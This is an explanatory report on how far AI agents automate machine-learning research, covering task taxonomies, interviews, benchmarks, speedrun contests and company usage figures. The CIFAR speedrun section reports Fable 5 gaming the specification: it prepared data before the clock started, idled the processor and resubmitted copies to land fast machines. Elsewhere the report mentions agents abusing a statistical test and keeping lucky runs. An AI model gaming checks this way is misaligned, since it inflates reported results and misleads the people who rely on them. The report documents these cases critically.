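# Which research skills lag when AI automates machine learning work

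## What does machine learning research consist of?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that develops programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Researchers look for better ways to build, train, test and understand these programs. Much of their work now concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Companies then train these models further to answer questions, write software and do other work. At companies such as OpenAI, researchers hand a growing share of their research to AI models. How much they can hand over depends on the tasks involved, and the research includes a good deal besides programming.

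*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), a task list from the research institute Epoch AI, divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI later used the same phases in *Research acceleration* (2026) to classify what its own AI models do. The phases are easiest to see in a project small enough to follow from beginning to end.

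### One small project

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new optimizer on a small language model. The model holds millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it predicts the next piece of text, a formula measures how wrong the prediction was (the loss), and calculus gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient). The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. The simplest version is

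new θ = old θ − η × g

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η, the learning rate, for the size of the step. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step for each parameter separately. The researcher has an idea for a further refinement and hopes it will reach the same loss in fewer steps, which would make training cheaper.

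Before anyone writes code, somebody has to decide to work on an optimizer rather than spend the same month and processors on cleaner training data. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers to describe their working days, and one said they spent a lot of time just figuring out which problem is important and where there is "headroom" for progress. There is no rule for deciding this. An optimizer that saves three percent might be worth a great deal to a company with an enormous training bill, or nothing if the saving disappears in larger models. The judgment people use to choose among questions, ideas and experiments when they have no score to go by is usually called research taste.

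In the design stage, researchers decide how large the model should be, what text it should train on, and what result would count against the idea. Another of Owen's interviewees looked for experiments with two distinct possible outcomes, so that the result would distinguish between the competing hypotheses. For an optimizer, design is mostly a matter of making the comparison fair. The learning rate that suits Adam may not suit the new optimizer, so researchers have to try several learning rates for both. They also have to repeat the best runs from different random starting points, because two runs of the same setup rarely end at exactly the same loss.

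The next step is building the code and datasets. The researcher writes the new update rule, fits it into an existing training program, prepares the text and fixes bugs. One interviewee estimated about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Bugs that crash the program are easier to notice than those that don't. If one of the running averages has a wrong sign, the program might still run and the model might still learn, but slightly worse than it should, and the researcher could easily mistake that for evidence against the idea.

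Running an experiment in a small project is partly waiting, but the researcher also watches the loss and decides when to step in. If the loss shoots up at step 4,000, for example, the researcher has to choose between letting the run recover and restarting it from a saved copy. This phase involves much more work at a large company, and Epoch AI splits it into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of processors healthy, and keeping the models that serve the public stable. Among Owen's interviewees, people with small experiments hardly mentioned running them as separate work, while one with large experiments kept a big spreadsheet of planned jobs and their timetable.

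If the new optimizer reaches the target loss in eight percent fewer steps, analysis has to establish whether that is a meaningful improvement. The gap may be no wider than the variation between repeated runs. Each step may take so much longer that training takes more hours overall. Adam, the baseline, may have had less careful tuning. Even a sound result on a small model may not hold for one a thousand times larger. This phase also includes studying finished models, models in public use and other groups' work.

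Finally, the researcher writes up the result, colleagues object to parts of it, and somebody decides whether the optimizer deserves a larger trial. That last step belongs to "decide" again, as the phases don't always follow the order in which they are listed. Owen describes the workflow as recursive. An odd loss curve during the run phase leads the researcher to guess at causes, then design, build, run and interpret a small experiment, so a whole cycle of research can take place inside one phase of another.

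### More than sixty tasks, scored from 0 to 5

Epoch AI modeled the list on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each. Economists use it to estimate which jobs a technology might affect. Its nearest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which would cover almost anything the optimizer researcher does. Epoch AI therefore divided the work more finely, splitting each of the six phases into subcategories that contain more than sixty tasks in all.

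The authors split a task in two if AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They divided tasks especially finely where taste matters, such as in choosing whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage such choices. They also considered sorting tasks by the stages of a model's life (first training, later training, use), but decided against it because tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared under every stage.

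Each task has a score for how far current AI automates it. The examples on the right apply the scale to one task from the optimizer project, finding out why the loss shot up at step 4,000.

| Score | Role of AI | What this would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | The researcher reads the logs alone. |
| 1 | Marginal | AI explains an unfamiliar error message, and the work otherwise goes on as before. |
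| 2 | Assists | AI plots the gradients and suggests causes. The researcher drives and reviews everything. |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI tests the causes that the researcher picked out. The researcher pieces the findings together and makes the call. |
| 4 | Leads | Asked to fix the run, AI finds the cause and repairs it. The researcher supervises and approves. |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI notices the jump, repairs the run and resumes it with little or no human involvement. |

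The scores are the authors' estimates for AI as of mid-2026. The authors call the exercise "quite subjective" and would like to see better methods, such as companies' internal benchmarks. The list also appeared in a newsletter whose posts give their writers' views, not those of Epoch AI as a whole.

A deeper problem with adding up the scores is that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to master before research sped up dramatically. Some tasks may become unnecessary. For example, AI systems that share their results directly might never need to write each other memos. The paper acknowledges that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. I think the list serves a more modest purpose than its title suggests, and serves it well, by showing which parts of the job a given test leaves out.

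### Terms for describing the automation

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and rented processors. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts agents with chatbots, which mainly answer questions and follow instructions in conversation. If a researcher wanted to compare two optimizers at three learning rates, a chatbot would write code for the researcher to paste in, while an agent would edit the training program, start the six runs, read the logs and report the results.

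The model cannot do this by itself, because it only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold is built around a loop. The software passes the task to the model, the model replies with a request (to start a run, say), the software carries out the request and returns the output, and the model takes its next step. Bolin describes such a loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* as the core logic of a coding agent from OpenAI. In the optimizer project, the scaffold might determine whether the agent still has a record on the second day of the learning rates it tried on the first. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

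Some parts of the project are verifiable tasks, meaning that someone can check success easily and reliably. For example, a short test can compare the output of the new update rule with a calculation done by hand. Verifiable tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, and Barber and Denain report that practice environments for this kind of training have become central to how the leading companies train their models. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment of them may also be systematically wrong. Explaining why the new optimizer works is a fuzzy task, since a whole field can find the same mistaken explanation convincing. Many research questions fall between the two. Whether the saving persists in a model a thousand times larger has a definite answer, but finding it would take a training run that few people would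 pay for on a hunch.

Even a verifiable task can go wrong if the check doesn't measure the goal well. An agent told to get the lowest possible loss on held-out text could add that text to the training data, which would lower the loss without improving the optimizer. Reward hacking means raising the score that others use to judge the work without doing what the score was meant to measure.

A system is jagged if it is strong at one task and weak at another that people find no harder. For example, an agent might write a fast, correct version of the optimizer in an hour and then compare it with an untuned Adam. Few people who could write the optimizer would find it difficult to tune Adam for the comparison. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) is subtitled "The jagged frontier".

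The optimizer project is capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable or more efficient. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. A colleague could take the same small model and test whether the new optimizer makes it more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Much of the code would be the same, but the measurement would be quite different, because there is no formula for "what users want to hear" as there is for loss.

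In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research. This would happen on a small scale if the optimizer reduced the compute needed to train the next model and agents running on that model then found a better optimizer.

### What researchers expected in 2024

Interviews that Owen published in August 2024 show what eight people in the field expected before agents could do much of this work. Four of them had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects. In an hour-long interview, each participant described the job, predicted what AI would automate over the next five years and commented on two proposed tests for agents.

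They disagreed about how quickly automation would come. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two thought AI would help mainly with routine programming. One of the skeptics estimated that an assistant could raise a researcher's productivity by at most 20 to 50 percent, and considered even that optimistic.

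All eight participants expected automation to reach implementation, such as coding and debugging, before it reached hypothesis formation or the analysis of results. Owen's summary lists writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier to automate, and high-level planning and analyzing results as harder. Detailed experiment planning fell in the uncertain middle, partly because participants disagreed about how formulaic it is. Senior researchers already hand such planning to juniors, which suggests that it can at least be separated from choosing a research direction.

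The obstacles they named were reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. Unreliability is a particular problem in research. One participant imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and hearing back that the attempt had failed. The failure could mean that the method doesn't work or that the agent made a mistake. In the optimizer project, a researcher who couldn't tell which would have to redo the work, so the agent would have saved very little effort.

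Interview participants disagreed about how much it would matter if agents mastered only the implementation. In one proposed test, an agent would swap a component of a language model for a more efficient version, retrain the model and measure the result. Five participants thought that an agent capable of such work would speed up research significantly, and one said it would automate 60 percent of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". That participant also argued that in really new work, writing the code yourself helps you understand the problem, so handing it over may make the results harder to explain later.

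The time a task takes is a poor guide to its importance. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and choosing a hypothesis matter enormously, though these seem to take little time of their own. An agent could do the work that fills most of a researcher's week and still leave the researcher to make the choices the project depends on.

Eight interviews are a small sample, the time estimates were rough guesses, and the participants were reasoning from the models of 2024. Still, participants who disagreed about how soon automation would come and how much partial automation would help gave the same order. This suggests the hypothesis that agents are further along in building than in judgment, which tests of newer agents can support or undermine. On the six-phase list, agents would be furthest along in "build" and much of "run", and least far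 along in "decide" and "analyze".

However, the phases do not separate the two skills cleanly. Picking the best of five learning rates is a decision, but it only requires comparing scores. Finding a sign error that slows learning without crashing the program is part of building, but it takes judgment even to suspect that the bug exists. If agents turned out to be good at the first task and bad at the second, their performance would depend more on how easily someone can check the work than on its phase.

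## How well do agents do when a score defines success?

Some research problems have a score to raise or lower, and an agent can work on one for days with little help. It reads the current training program, proposes a change, trains a model and compares the new score with the best so far. If the score is better, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it returns to the previous version, notes what it tried and picks something else. Researchers often call this hill climbing. It mostly exercises the "build" and "run" phases of the six phases of research, and whoever picked the score has already done the largest part of "decide".

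Random variation between runs makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose the losses of identical runs have a standard deviation of σ, and an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, once each. On average, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5σ better than the baseline, so an agent that keeps whichever change scores best will build on one that did nothing. Repeating each run n times cuts the uncertainty of the average to σ/√n but takes n times as much computing, so the agent has to keep deciding which results are worth repeating.

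### Benchmark scores since 2024

Clark's *Automating AI Research* gathers scores that show how quickly agents have improved at this sort of work. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) CORE-Bench gives an agent the code behind a published paper, and the agent has to install it, run it and answer questions about the output. In September 2024 the best agent, which ran on GPT-4o, scored about 21.5 percent on the hardest tasks. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95.5 percent, and one of the benchmark's authors declared it solved. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. It measures the share of competitions in which the agent's entry would have earned a medal. The best result rose from 16.9 percent in October 2024, with OpenAI's o1, to 64.4 percent in February 2026,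 with Google's Gemini 3.

In Anthropic's own test, a model speeds up a small program that trains a language model on ordinary processors. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours for a fourfold speedup. That estimate covers only a day's work, so it doesn't show how much faster a person could make the program in a month.

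*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is harder because the agent has to turn a raw model into a useful one. Each agent started with a small base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice at following instructions. The agent had ten hours, one H100 (an Nvidia processor for AI work) and internet access to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average from 7.5 percent to 23.2 percent. The versions that the models' own developers had trained averaged 51.1 percent, so the agent closed 36 percent of the gap between the base models and these versions. By April, according to Clark, the top agents scored 25 to 28 percent.

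Some of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because base models often fail a test by answering in the wrong format. One scored 8.5 percent on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give 25 percent. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and did no training, the average rose to 18.1 percent.

The agents' results also varied widely between tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. However, Google was building a general assistant, and the agent only had to do well on one test. In creative writing, which another language model graded, Opus 4.6's models averaged 7.8 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for the developers' versions. The ease of checking answers doesn't seem to explain this variation, because the agents also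 did poorly on competition mathematics, where checking is trivial.

In one logged example of this loop, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train Gemma to write short Python functions. It found a dataset, wrote the training program and added a filter to keep test questions out of the training data. It then started a run on 203,178 examples that needed almost fifteen hours. The run timed out after nearly six hours, with 38 percent done. The agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, trained successfully, fixed an error about a missing file, and used its last hour for a slightly larger run. The score rose from 0 to 37.3 percent, and the model fees came to $4.62. The agent programmed fluently, but it wasted more than half its time on a run that couldn't finish, as the progress bar already showed.

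### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on unseen text as fast as possible. Everyone uses the same eight processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

The contest's best-known product is Muon, an optimizer from October 2024. The simplest optimizers step straight down the gradient. Most parameters of a language model sit in large matrices, though, and a few directions tend to dominate the gradient of such a matrix, so a step changes those directions a lot and the others hardly at all. Muon evens out the step. A matrix stretches space by different factors in different directions (its singular values), and Muon pushes all of these factors toward 1 by repeating

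X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

where X starts as a scaled running average of the gradients. Each round turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the directions alone. With a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, a value of 0.10 becomes 0.20, then 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00. Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and developers later adopted it for far larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

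In April METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, sorted the 77 records by how non-obvious the idea was. Shallow changes tune existing settings or swap in existing parts, such as a lower value for a constant or a newer version of a library. Moderate changes adapt a known technique and take some expertise. Deep changes introduce a new idea or apply one from another field in a non-obvious way. METR reserved "breakthrough" for new research that others widely adopt, like Muon. One researcher did the sorting with help from Claude, so the labels are a matter of judgment.

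Shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup. Because speedups multiply, all the deeper ideas, including Muon, account for a factor of only about 1.5. This seems to support Clark's argument that AI advances mainly through unglamorous engineering and that agents might push it forward without radical ideas. But the largest share, a factor of 6.7, came from techniques that contributors imported directly from papers and libraries, and somebody had to invent those first. One contributor gained 30 percent by switching to a newly released library, a shallow change that relied on the deeper work of building the library.

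By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of them deep, but recent human records looked much the same, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. Nobody has said how much human direction Station had or how many failed attempts preceded its success.

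METR (2026) then ran its own agents in July, giving each of six models up to $10,000, five days and 32 processors, starting from record 78. Claude Opus 4.8's final program ran about 1.5 percent faster than the starting program, and GPT-5.5's ran about 1 percent faster. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had also logged progress, but it disappeared when METR reran their programs, because the models had kept lucky runs.

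METR asked two prolific contributors how long their records had taken, and estimated from their answers that each 1 percent gain took very roughly 16 hours of labor, or $2,500. People's gains grew about in proportion to the hours they spent, while the newer agents gained about the same amount from each doubling of their budget. Agents can therefore be ahead at low spending, but people eventually overtake them as spending rises. METR calls the spending at which the two are level the expenditure horizon, and estimated it at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These estimates are sensitive to the cost of human labor, and would fall to $120 and $160 respectively if a 1 percent gain by people cost $1,000. One of the contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," whereas the agents spent 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments, probably wastefully.

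### Longer runs without the internet

A newer track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of minutes. The model and data stay fixed, and participants may change only the optimizer, its schedules and settings, and the parameters' starting values. The AI company Prime Intellect has run agents on this track twice.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus completed the speedrun in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But the agents could read other people's submissions, and central parts of the winning recipe came from those submissions. In one phase, the company accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

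Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps. The human record by then was 2,600. They knew that a better method existed, but not what it was. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed starting points and reach an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Luck alone would get past that margin about once in a thousand tries. (The margin of 0.0014 is about three standard errors if single runs vary by σ ≈ 0.0013, since 0.0013/√8 ≈ 0.00046.)

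Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run. The share of the gap that a model closed is (3,290 − its best step count) / (3,290 − 2,600). Fable, Opus and Sonnet are Claude models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best steps | Gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent scaffold) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
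| Kimi K3 (Kimi Code scaffold) | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,170 | 3,110 | 26.1% | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3,225 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 1.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,200 | 3,150 | 20.3% | 1.8 |
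| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,214 | 3,214 | 11.0% | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 3,220 | 10.1% | 0.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | – | 3,230 | 8.7% | 0.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 8.4% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 1.6 |

The ranking needs some care, partly because Fable 5 worked for almost nine days and Grok 4.6 for little more than half a day. After 24 hours, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps, less than the roughly 54 steps by which two runs of the same model typically differ at that point. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one, so these are good runs rather than typical ones. Still, Fable 5 and Opus 5 stayed in front whether the company compared models over the same number of hours, the same number of experiments or the same amount of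 text produced.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and they differed mainly in how they experimented. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models reran experiments with borderline results before deciding, and retested failed ideas after the recipe changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it started testing pairs of changes that each hurt performance alone but helped together.

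The rulebook gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs tended to rank near the top. In 42, the agent also found that most of the noise came from the random starting point, so it could compare two recipes from the same start and detect much smaller differences on the same budget. Researchers interviewed in 2024 expected agents to master coding well before they could analyze results. In these runs, the best agents pulled ahead largely through analysis, though they had a fast, reliable score to check their work against.

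When working on Muon, for example, Kimi K3 wrote a small simulation of the polynomial a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵ and searched for better coefficients. The ones it found brought the singular values to within 0.1 percent of 1, while the common setting left them anywhere from 0.68 to 1.13. It then trained a model with the new coefficients, but the loss was 3.289, no better than the 3.287 from the old ones, and the agent gave up the idea.

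Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new methods is a limit of the models or a product of the setup. The setup may well contribute, because an unfamiliar optimizer usually does badly until someone has tuned it, and a loop that keeps only improvements will tend to discard it before then. In the May runs, Prime Intellect saw agents test a new optimizer without adjusting the learning rate and then abandon it. InnovationEval, a test that explicitly requires a new method, addresses the question more directly.

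### Fable 5 on the CIFAR speedrun

The CIFAR speedrun is a smaller contest of the same kind, in which the goal is to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, as fast as possible on one processor. In a 2026 trial, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts without the internet. The program to beat took 1.98 seconds, and neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 beat it. Starting instead from an older program that took 2.59 seconds, they mostly shortened the training schedule, a shallow change.

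Fable 5 got the time down to 1.83 seconds, a real improvement of 7.6 percent. Its main idea was to start training on pictures shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, then move to 28 by 28, and finish at full size. Small pictures make the early steps take much less compute. People had used this trick for years on ImageNet, a larger image collection, but the public CIFAR programs lacked it. On METR's scale this is probably a moderate change, since Fable 5 applied a known technique to a neighboring problem, but it goes well beyond tuning. Opus 4.8 had thought of the same trick, but it wrongly recalled that the fastest programs already used it and never ran the test.

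Fable 5 also gamed the specification, a form of reward hacking. It prepared the training data before the clock started and left the processor idle for 60 seconds before the timed part, because a cooler chip runs slightly faster. In some attempts it repeatedly submitted near-identical copies of a program to try to get a fast machine. With such tricks included, the measured improvement was 22 percent. The other two models also gamed the rules, but less often and less cleverly. Fable 5 often used these tricks after it had declared the work finished and the scaffold had prompted it to continue. It used the word "genuine" only for its changes to the algorithm and the low-level code, so it could apparently distinguish those changes from the tricks.

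### What the score leaves out

Fable 5's best recipe in the NanoGPT runs needs 17 percent fewer steps than the baseline, but the track doesn't measure how long each step takes, so training might not finish any sooner. Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that these methods would carry over to larger models. Muon did carry over, but other groups could only establish that by training much larger models with it.

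People had also done much of the research before the agents began. They had chosen a problem where progress was possible and a measure that tracks that progress fairly well. Prime Intellect had locked the checking program because earlier agents had abused the statistical test. The agents also knew that a better method existed, which a researcher with a new idea usually doesn't know. Where someone can supply all this, the loop works on quite different problems. For example, Anthropic has used it on an alignment question, with agents trying to beat the score of a human-designed method.

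The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made in METR's runs, judged them on more than speed, and would have accepted roughly 70 percent of them. The maintainer especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying the timings in its own logs. Others were too brittle to accept, such as freezing part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time only if you know in advance exactly where training will stop. Most of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and less useful for improving other models.

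## What do AI companies report about their own research?

The speedrun agents worked on a problem that already had a single numerical score. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic use agents all day on work that has no such score, like repairing a broken training run or deciding whether an odd result matters. In 2026, both companies published figures on what these agents do and how often they succeed. Outsiders couldn't collect this data themselves, but the companies choose what to count and what to release.

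### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met a goal it set a year earlier, to have an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Such a system could do most of the optimizer project once somebody had chosen the optimizer and planned a fair comparison. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The company cites its own measurements as evidence that it met the goal, but doesn't say what score was required. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

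In the most quoted of these measurements, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor by mid-August, or 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The figure adds up the running time of agents working in parallel, including those that other agents started. A researcher who leaves five agents comparing learning rates for five hours adds 25 agent-hours, whether or not the comparison was useful.

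By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. The value of this use rose even faster. The dollar amounts below are what customers would pay for it at list prices, not what it costs OpenAI. The September amounts are calculated from the monthly increases in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

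| Agent use at OpenAI in 2026 | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | – | 5.7 |
| Daily value, median researcher | over $600 | about $1,480 | $2,400 |
| Daily value, 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

OpenAI cautions that more activity is only one possible reason for the rise in value. Researchers also moved to more expensive models, and the models and their scaffolds changed.

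OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases and counted the tokens (the fragments of words that a model produces) in each. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. This fits what researchers expected in 2024, but token counts are a poor measure of who makes the decisions. An agent might write 100,000 tokens of code for an optimizer and then one sentence recommending that the company drop it, so planning would look small even if agents did all of it.

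The best evidence in the September post that agents are useful may be that researchers now ask colleagues for help less often, which they probably wouldn't do if the agents' answers didn't work. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

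### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

For the September post, OpenAI took a random 2 percent of conversations from January to July and had an AI classifier judge whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose over the period, but in the last six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

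Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes much of the work whose results are hard to judge. If an agent repairs a crashing program, the classifier can detect that the program runs again, but if the agent explains why a new optimizer works, the conversation may end without anyone knowing whether the explanation is right. The success rates therefore mostly measure work that somebody could check fairly soon.

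In November, OpenAI reported how often agents finished tasks without human intervention, using an updated method. According to EconoTimes, in October agents finished 46 percent of tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks that take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents always finish 60 percent of one kind of task and 10 percent of another. If 26 percent of the tasks are of the easier kind, the overall rate is 0.26 × 60 + 0.74 × 10 = 23 percent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to 72 percent, the overall rate becomes 46 percent with no change in the agents. Changes in delegation are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the speedrun results show that the models did improve between March and October. But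 the published rates don't show how much of the increase came from each.

The rates also differ widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model to produce answers) and serving (doing so for many users at once). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) says agents failed 75 percent of the complex inference tasks. That goes too far, since some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

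Monitoring runs and writing serving code are both engineering, which the people interviewed in 2024 expected agents to master first. If agents were strong at building and weak at judgment, that would not lead us to expect a 54-point gap between two engineering tasks. Agents also don't lack a general ability to make code faster, since Claude Mythos Preview sped up a small training program 52-fold. But that program was self-contained and had a fixed test of correctness. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system and divide memory among many requests, and some of its faults may appear only under real traffic. Someone monitoring a run mostly looks for known signs of trouble, and a false alarm does little harm. These differences might explain the gap, but so might a difference in task length, or a habit of giving agents only the serving tasks that people find hard.

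OpenAI's researchers value coding agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. Yet in interviews, according to The Rundown AI, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", a common name for poor work that AI produces in bulk. An agent that produces many analyses quickly can still be useful when some are wrong, as long as someone can identify the wrong ones.

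The interviewees said people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. "Helped generate" could mean anything from proposing the central idea to running the experiment that suggested it, so this is a hint that agents are starting to contribute ideas, but it doesn't show how much. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

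### Who decides at Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a broader account of its own work. It distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which it describes as choosing experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next. In engineering, people still give Claude a goal but no longer have to give it a method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic still sees large gaps in both areas when Claude has to choose the goals.

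By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Staff don't fully agree about the quality, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

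Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have tolerated the errors, so it didn't necessarily save four years of work.

Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds in working sessions with staff. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude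 tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

Anthropic's 76 percent for May and OpenAI's 46 percent for October are hard to compare. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long a person would need. The companies also use different judges, and their researchers may delegate different work. The crash shows that an open-ended task can still have a result that is easy to check. The engineer didn't know what the answer would look like, but once Claude had found the flag, anyone could check it by running the jobs again.

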